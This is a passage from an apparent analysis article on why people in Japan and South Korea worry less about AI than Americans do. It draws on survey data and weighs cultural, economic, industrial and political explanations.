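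Other surveys make Japan look less enthusiastic. Ipsos has repeatedly found that Japanese people are among the least nervous about AI. But Chai and Crabtree point out that in its 2025 survey of 30 countries, Japan ranked second to last for trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly, just above the United States. People in both countries doubt their governments, but far more Americans are worried about AI.

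The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. That difference helps to explain optimism in countries such as India, but it can't explain why Japan and South Korea, which are both rich, are less worried than the United States. In an earlier study of 17 countries by the same partners, Japan was among the least trusting. About 70% of people in the newer survey said AI needs regulation, so optimism about AI doesn't seem to lead many people to want it unregulated.

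Anno told reporters that Japan has "a cultural affinity towards AI and technology". Many people make this argument, often citing the friendly robots in Japanese comics. It fits the low level of worry but not the low level of trust, or the small share of companies that were using generative AI when Anno's party wrote its manifesto.

A shortage of workers is a more convincing explanation for Japan, where the working-age population has been shrinking for decades. A self-driving bus keeps a rural route open if the company can't find drivers, but puts people out of work in a city with plenty of drivers. Anno estimates that self-driving vehicles could do the work of about 3 million people, according to Asia Times. Because workers are scarce, he can present automation as help for overstretched workers, while American politicians have to speak to many voters who expect AI to take their jobs.

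South Korea is aging quickly too, but its young people often struggle to find good jobs, and Hyundai's workers evidently don't see a labor shortage. The chip industry may matter more there. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's advanced memory for AI systems, so South Koreans can connect the AI boom with exports, wages and the value of their shares. But Americans are much more worried about AI, even though the United States has Nvidia and most of the leading AI companies, and many Americans own shares in them through their pensions.

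Experience with AI doesn't explain the low level of worry in both countries either. Relatively few Japanese people use chatbots, so many may not have had a reason to dislike them yet. But South Koreans are among the most enthusiastic buyers of ChatGPT subscriptions, and they worry about AI even less than Japanese people do.

Politics probably explains part of the gap. South Korea's two main parties both promised public investment in AI, so their supporters heard broadly the same message. In the United States, AI's best-known supporters are Donald Trump, a divisive president, and a few very rich men. However, most Americans already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, before Trump returned to office, so distrust of the people promoting AI may have added to their concern but probably did not cause it.
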